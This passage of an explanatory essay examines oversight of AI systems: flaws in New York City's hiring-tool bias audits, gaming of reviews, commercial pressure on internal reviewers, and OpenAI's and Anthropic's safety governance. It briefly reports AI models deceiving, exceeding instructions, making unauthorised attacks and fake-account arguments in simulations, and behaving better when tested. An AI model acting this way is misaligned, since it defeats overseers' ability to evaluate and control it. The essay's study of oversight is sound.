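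Pooling data from different employers gives the auditor more to work with, but it can make opposite problems cancel out. Suppose employers X and Y use the same tool, and each has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 (group B) |
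| Employer Y | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.44 (group A) |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 (40%) | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 0.94 (group B) |

Both employers could truthfully post 0.94, even though applicants to X from group B are half as likely to move forward as those from group A. At Y the disadvantage is slightly larger and falls on group A, but that does not help the applicants X turned down.

A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of applicants and the number selected in each group at every employer. If X and Y were the warehouse and the office of a single employer, its company-wide ratio would be just as misleading, so the reviewer also needs these figures for each type of job and each stage of hiring at which the employer uses the tool. With raw counts, anyone can recalculate the ratios and try other groupings, which a table of finished ratios doesn't allow.

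Finer breakdowns leave few people in each group. The department's sample audit includes 17 Native American women, of whom seven moved forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. A single ratio from such a small group is weak evidence of either bias or fairness, and someone could move it across the threshold by changing very little. Several years of data from the same version of the tool would help.

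Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits the Cornell researchers collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio if the employer has followed this rule.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of those are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's. Reviewers should ask for the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

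The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit that met every requirement of Local Law 144 could leave out the supermarket's age gap of 13% against 24% (a ratio of 0.54).

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

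If all 17 problems are real and include the one the city found, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. Some may not be real, since the state counted potential violations. But even if half were harmless, the city would have missed most of the rest.

The city's reviewers had not followed their own procedures. The department has a formal workbook for investigations and can ask the city's technology office for expertise, but it used neither for these decisions. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who led the department at the time, had told the City Council six months earlier that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Reviewers need much more expertise to judge whether an auditor used suitable data than to check that an employer has posted a report, so those without it can easily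 end up checking paperwork.

Mayuga also said that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that it received two during the audit period. So few complaints are poor evidence that employers were complying, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that the employer skipped an audit. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer.

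Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union listed the 32 companies because all of them had published audits. The comparison therefore shows only how poorly the city examined employers that had posted audits. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to look for violators, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows the department to do so and that it rarely did.

### What the city has done since

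The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, proper tracking, regular help from the technology office, interviews, and demonstrations of the tools. The demonstrations may be the most useful, because a reviewer who watches a recruiter work can see how much the recruiter relies on the score.

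But the department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some of them. Unless the department looks for violations itself, employers that post nothing and tell nobody remain the least likely to be noticed.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes a city strategy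 on AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Law firms have been warning of tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 since January, though they also sell the advice that employers would then need. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

City council member Julie Won introduced a bill in May 2026 to create an AI oversight office inside the department. Harmalkar's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* traces the bill to the Comptroller's audit. The office would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties. The bill went to committee. Separately, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect people who work for the city. The study does not cover private employers.

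More staff and a tougher commissioner could make a large difference, but these are changes to the reviewer's resources, and their results are not yet known. Repeating the Comptroller's comparison would measure those results. City reviewers and state auditors would both examine the same new set of 32 posted audits and, this time, a random sample of employers that had posted nothing.

### The impact statements that NeurIPS required

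AI research had a shorter experiment of this kind in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required submitted papers to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. The organisers told authors that a paper would not be rejected because of its statement alone. They also supplied a sentence for theoretical papers saying that the work had no foreseeable consequence for society, which authors could copy without considering the question.

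*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts a sample of the statements by theme. The themes included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some statements recommended ways to reduce the harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine, Sedille and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of the statements from all the conference's 2020 papers. It concludes that a requirement like this needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what people write.

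Both studies analysed text, so they show what researchers wrote but not whether anyone changed a dataset or dropped an experiment. Authors also submitted the statements with their finished papers, after the research was done. The Stanford board avoided this problem by tying its review to funding.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks, among many questions about methods, whether the paper discusses possible harms to society. A checklist invites box-ticking even more than an essay does, but a reviewer can check a "yes" against the paper in a minute, whereas it is hard to tell whether a vague paragraph about societal impact is true.

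### Signs of gaming

Each of these has innocent explanations, so it is a reason to check the system and not a reason to refuse it.

- *Reused wording.* The section on risks matches one from an earlier project that passed, occasionally with the other product's name still in it. Teams that share a component can reasonably share its description. Ask someone on the team to explain, without the form, how the risk would arise in this product.
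- *Narrowed scope.* A refused tool comes back with a more modest description, or an audit covers one region or a single good year. New York lets employers limit the data in this way, and its guidance says that the audit should explain why. Ask for last month's usage records, which show who used the tool and for what.
- *Split projects.* Besides watching for several small submissions from one team, ask what else has to launch before this part is of any use to anyone. If the answer is three other submissions, review all four together.
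- *A change of reviewer after a refusal.* The team withdraws the project and submits it to another office, or waits until the strictest reviewer is on holiday. Reviewers do leave and projects do move, so the remedy is to keep the refusal and its reasons in the project's file, where the next reviewer will read them. When a company presents an outside audit, ask whether anyone else has audited the same tool and request those results as well.

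Some systems can behave better during a test than in everyday use, so reviewers should compare test results with records of everyday use.

Checking every resubmission this thoroughly would slow down honest teams. A company can run the quick comparison of old and new versions on all of them, and keep interviews and reviews of usage records for projects that show one of these signs. It can also give a few randomly chosen projects the full check, because developers will learn which signs reviewers look for.

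## Protecting internal reviewers from commercial pressure

Reviewers who know exactly what a team has changed may still approve a bad system if refusing it would hurt their own careers. Most people who review AI products work for the company that wants to sell those products. The company's ordinary decisions about who manages the reviewers, what it rewards and when a review starts can have much the same effect as an order to approve.

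### How pressure reaches a verdict

Suppose the supermarket's reviewer reports to the head of store operations, who asked for the hiring tool and wants it running before Christmas. He sets her pay and decides whether she gets an assistant next year. Even if he never mentions the review, she knows that rejecting the tool will disappoint him.

Suppose a reviewer receives a $2,000 bonus if a tool launches on time. If the tool turns out to be seriously harmful, there is a one in ten chance that the company blames her and she loses her job, which would cost her $40,000. If the probability of serious harm is p, her expected loss from approving the tool is p × 0.1 × $40,000, or $4,000 × p. That is less than the bonus whenever p is below 50%. The break-even rule in the earlier example set the limit at 10%, so a reviewer who thought only about money would approve tools with up to five times the acceptable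 risk.

If the company abolishes the reviewer's bonus and changes nothing else, she gains nothing by approving, and any risk becomes a reason to refuse. The company would then have needless blocks instead of missed harms. Few reviewers are this selfish, but a small personal stake can be enough to sway a close decision.

Product managers, who run the teams that build and launch products, describe similar incentives. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the tech industry, then surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that it is a disaster for a company to stop people from shipping without telling them how to proceed. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle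 to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it wasn't clear what "responsible" meant.

The study relies on participants' own accounts of their work. Google funded it. A large Californian technology company sent out the call for interviewees, and some interviewees recommended others, so the sample may lean towards people who already cared about the subject. Only about half of the survey respondents were product managers by title.

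Ali conducted 25 interviews, reported by Stanford HAI, with ethics staff at companies of at least 6,000 employees. Many had worked at more than one such company. The staff lacked formal authority, so they had to win over one product team at a time, and some teams resisted because they expected fairness work to reduce user engagement. Ali concluded that an ethics worker who approaches a product team as an equal "can simply be ignored".

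Lack of time has a similar effect. If the supermarket's reviewer finds the age gap in the second month of development, the engineers can remove graduation dates in a week. By three days before launch, the company has already trained its store managers and cancelled the old software. The harm to applicants is the same, but a delay would cost far more, so whoever decides is more likely to refuse it. Ethics staff told Ali that teams had called them in at about that stage.

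Other concerns never reach anyone who could act on them. One product manager told Smith and colleagues, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Many of the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior managers had set, and expected those managers to make the ethical decisions. Engineers and ethics staff in earlier studies thought product managers made those decisions, so each group could reasonably believe that another was responsible.

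Concerns can also be lost at any step up the hierarchy. If four people stand between a tester and the chief executive, and each passes on 80% of the concerns they hear, the chief executive hears about 41% of the tester's concerns. This can happen even if each person leaves out only what seems minor or badly timed.

Finally, a manager can overrule the reviewer, as managers in Ali's study did when ethics staff asked for delays. After a few defeats, reviewers may stop raising objections they expect to lose, and the records will then show fewer disagreements.

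*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this loss of influence "ethics suppression". The review still exists and its staff may be sincere, but competition gradually deprives it of time and authority. Ethics washing, by contrast, concerns the image a company presents to outsiders. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only documents, such as company policies and public statements. It is useful as a list of things to look for, but documents can't show what a reviewer decided not to say, and the interviews are better evidence for that.

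### What goes along with more testing

The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that committed leaders and clear incentives may help. Only 25% of respondents had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Steps that need fewer resources and that one person can take alone, such as protecting private data, were more common. Respondents whose leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report every practice the survey asked about. Those with clear incentives were more likely to report most practices, including audits and bias tests, but incentives had no clear link to protecting privacy or documenting data and models.

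The researchers report that a company policy on generative AI made adversarial testing about 14 times more likely, but this figure, the largest in the study, is an odds ratio (14.44). If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, that ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, or eight to nine times the share.

That would still be a very large difference, but the policy may not have caused it. A company that takes risks seriously will probably both write a policy and pay for testing. The same policy might achieve very little at a company with no testers or budget.

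### A test of an ethics office's power

A company may have an ethics office and still make every decision as it would have without one. Researchers who study ethics washing have adapted a test for this from a 1971 theory of power inside organisations. An office has power if it controls decisions or resources that other departments depend on, so that closing it would seriously disrupt the company. It has to meet three conditions, each at least to some degree:

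- It handles an uncertainty that matters to the company, such as whether a product will harm people or break the law.
- The company can't easily replace it with another department or a contractor.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and the company's main work would soon slow down without it.

If the supermarket could close its ethics office on Friday and still launch the hiring tool on Monday as planned, the office has no power over the tool. It has some power if the launch would have to stop because nobody else can sign the approval or run the age comparison.

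To judge whether a company's ethics office has real influence, outsiders can ask which projects need its approval, whether it has ever refused one and what happened next, and whether other departments follow its requirements when these are inconvenient. The researchers argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes people answers. Silence is then some evidence that the office is for show, though the company could have other reasons for saying nothing.

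An office can pass this test and still fail at its job. It may have authority but only three staff for a thousand projects. The company may respect its verdicts except when a deadline is close, or executives may use it to cover up misconduct. The test also measures the office's influence but not whether that influence is good. An office that held up every launch for six months would be very disruptive to bypass and might prevent no harm. So a company should look at the office's error rates as well as its power.

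Companies give an internal review office power when they need the office. Pressure from regulators, customers, investors or hard-to-replace employees can create that need. When the pressure fades, the office may lose its influence even if nobody changes its charter.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decisions. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

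The advisory group's formal task is narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework for the group concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Most of what people call AI ethics, including the flattery in the GPT-4o update, falls below the threshold for severe harm.

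The committee has wider powers. OpenAI (2025) said in February that it could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and California's attorney general agreed not to object in return for promises. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require changes or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The company must also give the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over safety matters.

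Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". He found it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company.

Under the agreement, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that reviewed the agreements with California and Delaware, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

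The rule gives a director who wants to refuse a launch a strong legal defence, but it does much less to restrain one who wants to approve it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires staying ahead of less careful competitors. Staying ahead requires money, and therefore launches. The director can then restate a commercial argument as an argument about the mission, and nobody can check which version persuaded them.

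Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee decisions they share responsibility for. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She considers the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals, but said companies have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they are governed.

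The foundation also has a financial interest. It owns 26% of the company, so a successful launch gives it more money for charity. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering that gain in a safety decision, but they will still know about it.

The two states addressed part of the overlap between the foundation's and the company's boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, already met it. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He joined the safety committee and may attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their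 duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer teaches with outside lawyers.

Kolter is entitled to everything the company's board regularly receives, and to anything else the board receives about safety. This helps only with problems that management reports to the board, so he won't learn this way about a tester's concern that never gets that far. However, the committee can also review the company's safety processes itself.

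California's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, but doesn't review models. The agreement is still harder to abandon than a company policy, because both sides must consent in writing to end it.

Directors who have the legal power to stop something can't always use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its CEO, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the firing, so the episode didn't test a safety veto. But a committee that halted a major launch would face pressure from many of the same employees and investors.

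### Anthropic after its share sale

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its main protection against commercial pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Stokel-Walker, the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three.

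| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The foundation appoints all of them | The trust appoints four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Financial stake of the overseer | The foundation owns 26% | The trustees have none |
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders and other people affected |
| Who can halt a release | A named committee of the foundation | The share sale prospectus doesn't make this clear |

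Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from a launch than OpenAI's foundation does, but OpenAI's committee has a clearer power to stop one. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule that would send decisions about dangerous models to Anthropic's board. The trust can replace a majority of the directors, and the directors could presumably dismiss a chief executive who ignored them, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

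Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which he thought might preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. People who share the founders' view of AI's dangers may also share their belief that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier of AI development.

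In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's graders advised Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

### What the companies have done when it was expensive

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited the model's deception and its willingness to exceed its instructions. This is the best evidence so far that safety staff at a frontier company can persuade it to call off a planned launch.

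Scrapping Astra 6.1 did OpenAI some harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came the day before the company's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Some people will still suspect one, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive.

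OpenAI has published its reasons for the decision but not a full account of who recommended what, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group persuaded Altman, the chief executive, the committee stepped in, or he needed no persuading. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the move but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how such choices are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

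Baronchelli also pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, we can't tell whether the refusal was a correct flag or a needless block. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which makes a correct flag more likely.

On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Among other things, it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's refusal to release one model therefore doesn't mean that it was right to approve GPT-6 Astra.

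In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed down its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A few weeks earlier, the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had done much of the assessment of such dangers. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and senior staff in other teams took over each subject. But no single team now sees all the risks together, and OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow down the model.

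OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July, less than a year after joining. According to Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, a person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had no plans to replace her directly. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) places her departure among several prominent exits at a time of growing safety concerns, but the timing doesn't explain why she left, and Ramesh gives no reason.

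OpenAI responded that ethics doesn't belong to one person or team and that several research teams consider it as they build models. This could be a better arrangement, because one ethicist can't follow every project and a researcher inside a team sees problems earlier. It could also produce the problem Smith and colleagues found, where each person assumes someone else has dealt with the ethics. OpenAI could address this by naming, for each launch, the person who is responsible for harms below the "severe" level.

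If OpenAI could lose its only ethicist and carry on unchanged, her post did not have much power. Its safety teams, which helped to stop a major model two months later, are a separate case. They had test scores and a process that could block a launch, and nothing public suggests that the ethicist had either.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. People disagree about whether this was a broken promise or a sensible correction. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

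The argument may be correct, but a company can use it at any time, because there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. Under the old policy, an internal reviewer who wanted to stop could point to a rule and ask whether its conditions were met. Now the reviewer has to persuade colleagues that stopping is wise even though competitors will continue, which is a much harder argument to win a week before a launch.

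### When the pressure produces a block

Commercial pressure can also stop work that should go ahead. The best-known possible case is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote with several co-authors in 2020. It covers the energy that training requires, the prejudice in text from the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

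Google reviews its employees' papers before publication. After Gebru's team submitted the paper to a conference, managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company didn't meet her conditions. Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Gebru's supporters answered that Google didn't normally review papers this way. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material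 and never for the quality of the literature review.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. That suggests people with no stake in Google's products would have approved it, which makes this a needless block by the working test. It doesn't prove that Google's managers acted to protect the business. They may have believed the paper was unfair to their field, and working at Google would have made that easier to believe. But if missing references were the problem, the managers could have made adding them a condition of approval.

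Whatever their motive, the managers were judging criticism of a technology their employer was selling. Google could have sent the paper to two outside experts with no stake in the outcome and shown the authors the experts' comments, which would have taken perhaps two weeks.

### Ways to protect reviewers

The simplest protection is to move reviewers out of the product department. Someone with no launch targets should set their pay, write their appraisals and control their budget. In a large company, this could be a chief risk officer who reports to a board committee. A supermarket chain reviewing a hiring tool might use its head of legal affairs, who has no deadline for launching it. Reviewers outside the department know less about the product, so they should sit in on the product team's meetings from the start.

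Reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on how many projects they approve or refuse. The company can judge their work by having someone else repeat a sample of their reviews, or by checking whether their written reasons fit what they knew at the time. A reviewer who made a careful decision that turned out badly should keep her job, because otherwise she will protect herself by refusing every doubtful project.

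Product teams also need a reason to cooperate. A company could count a completed review as part of finishing a product, so a manager can't earn a launch bonus without one. It can protect the reviewers' time by starting the review before anyone announces a launch date and giving them a fixed number of working days after the file is complete.

Any reviewer should be able to take a concern to the board committee without asking a manager first. The committee would receive some trivial complaints, but if it got 30 a year, reading them at an hour each would take one person less than a working week. That is a small burden compared with a serious harm that goes unaddressed because layers of managers filtered out the warning.

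The hardest question is whether executives should be able to overrule a refusal. American law forbids overruling a research ethics committee's refusal, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to adopt the same rule for its advisory group. The rule would protect bad refusals as well as good ones. It might also achieve less than it seems to, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can still choose people who are unlikely to refuse.

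A better first step is to let the chief executive overrule a refusal only in writing, with the reasons sent to the safety committee several days before the launch. The committee can then halt the release or let it proceed. An executive who thinks the reviewers are being timid can still overrule them, but must persuade people who don't have a launch target to meet. This works only if no committee member is also a director of the company and leadership can't remove a reviewer without the committee's consent.

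The company should also count how often executives overrule its reviewers. A high number is a clear warning, but zero could mean either that executives accept every refusal or that reviewers have stopped refusing anything executives want. To find out, the committee can ask reviewers privately, once a year, which launches they would have stopped if the decision had been theirs alone.

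## Choosing outside boards and paid auditors

A company doesn't control the careers of outside reviewers, so they avoid some of the pressure that internal reviewers face. But it usually still chooses them, decides what they see and can end the arrangement. An outside adviser may have no reason to please the company, but may also have no power over it. A paid auditor does have a reason to please the company, which can hire someone else next year.

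### Boards that can only advise

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. The members included several academics, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and one of the academics gave up his seat. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

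The council was going to meet four times that year and could only have given advice. Google's internal committee, which turned down the credit-scoring deal in 2020, had far more power. A company that wants a range of views on its board will eventually appoint someone many employees dislike, so it should decide beforehand how long members serve and what would justify removing one. If Google had set such rules, it could have applied them in answering the petition.

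Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, had an AI ethics board for four years, and at first it worked quite well. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Within weeks, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing such drones to stop school shootings. That went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

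The board had no power to stop the drone, and its vote had no such effect. The publicity around the resignations probably stopped it, but board members can resign only once.

Axon later set up a new advisory council and returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that looked for about 7,000 people on a watch list. Smith described the test as early field research, not a launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. The technology may have improved enough since 2019 to justify a different decision, but most of the board members who assessed it then had left before the Edmonton test.

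A company finds it harder to quietly ignore an outside board's advice if the board publishes it. West Midlands Police, in England, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The committee's members come from outside the force. They examine the force's data projects and advise the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the police. The chief constable can reject the advice, but the committee publishes its papers and minutes.

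In 2020 those papers revealed that a coding error had undermined a system for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had found the error themselves, and the police never used the system in their operations. So the public learned about a failed project that most organisations would have kept secret. The case is weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because the error might have ended the project anyway.

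The minutes record the committee's advice, but the police act on it months later, if at all. A reader has to trace a project through later meetings to find out what happened. The force could make this much easier by publishing a list of every recommendation, the chief constable's reply and what changed.

### The client who pays and can go elsewhere

Suppose a commercial ethics board charges $5,000 per review and a drug company sends it 40 studies a year, worth $200,000 in fees. If refusing one study creates a 10% chance that the company moves to a competitor, the refusal costs the board an expected $20,000 a year, four times the fee for that study.

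If strict boards lose clients, lenient ones will end up doing more of the reviews, even if no client asks for leniency and every reviewer is honest. Competition does improve the service when clients leave boards that are slow or disorganised, and clients notice slowness at once. But patients who join a badly reviewed study can't switch to another board.

American drug research has used this arrangement for decades. Independent institutional review boards (IRBs), which don't belong to the institutions that run or sponsor the research, reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. These figures come from *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office. Only 2% of American IRBs are independent, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*, and two companies,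 WCG and Advarra, dominate the drug reviews that independent boards do. Both have backing from private equity funds, which buy companies and usually hope to resell them at a profit.

Having only two large review companies could make it safer for them to refuse studies, because an angry client has fewer places to go. But an owner who hopes to sell the company in a few years wants it to grow quickly, and refusing studies doesn't help with that. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a brief from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, warns that private equity can create conflicts that affect reviews. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from the office of Elizabeth Warren, one of the senators who requested the GAO report, goes further and blames the private equity takeover for worsening both conflicts of interest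 and gaps in oversight.

These are good reasons for suspicion, but they aren't evidence of worse reviews. One commercial board did approve a fictitious medical device in an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009. But GAO found in 2023 that the two responsible agencies had never assessed how well any IRBs, commercial or not, protect people.

Those agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), oversee about 2,300 boards at 1,800 organisations. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and at that rate it would need at least 450 years to visit every organisation once. Both agencies sensibly consider how much research a board reviews when they choose which boards to inspect. But neither had worked out how many inspections would be enough, and inspectors check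 whether a board follows the regulations, which it can do while still reviewing research badly. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included finding ways to measure whether reviews work.

Defenders of commercial boards say they are faster and more consistent than university boards. Greater speed is plausible because reviewing is their whole business, while professors fit it around their other work. As for consistency, a single independent board would give a trial at 30 hospitals one answer, whereas 30 local boards might demand 30 different sets of changes. Since 2020 the government has required a single board for research that the department supports at more than one institution, and researchers expect the rule to bring independent boards more work.

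The consistency comes from using one board, though, and has little to do with profit. A central public board, like those in New Zealand and the United Kingdom, provides it too. A single board will also repeat any mistake it makes at all 30 hospitals. Speed is a benefit only if a fast board misses no more problems than a slow one, and GAO notes that there are no validated measures of effectiveness to check this. Eleven organisations that run IRBs told GAO that they followed recommended practices for good reviews. That is mildly encouraging, but it is their own account, and GAO warns against generalising from it.

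Independent nonprofit boards are a possible compromise. Penn Medicine describes a proposal for them by Holly Fernandez Lynch, an ethicist there, and Stephen Rosenfeld, who chaired a federal advisory committee on research protections. The boards would be separate from research institutions but use the efficient methods of commercial boards. This would remove the pressure from investors, but a nonprofit that depends on fees would still have to keep its clients.

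### Checking whether a frontier developer follows its own rules

Frontier AI companies write their own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and outsiders often can't tell whether the companies follow them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes ways for an independent reviewer to check. A compliance review covers only whether the company does what its framework requires, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. A separate "adequacy review" assesses whether the framework is good enough.

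The reviewer could be a Big Four accounting firm, a consultancy, a law firm, a specialist in AI or security audits, or an organisation that evaluates models, such as METR or Apollo Research. (METR is also among the paper's listed affiliations.) Accountants know how to run an audit and evaluators know the models, so the paper also considers pairing them. It describes three levels of ambition, of which these are the lowest and the highest:

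| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with experts in the subject |
| Evidence | Published policies, organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems |
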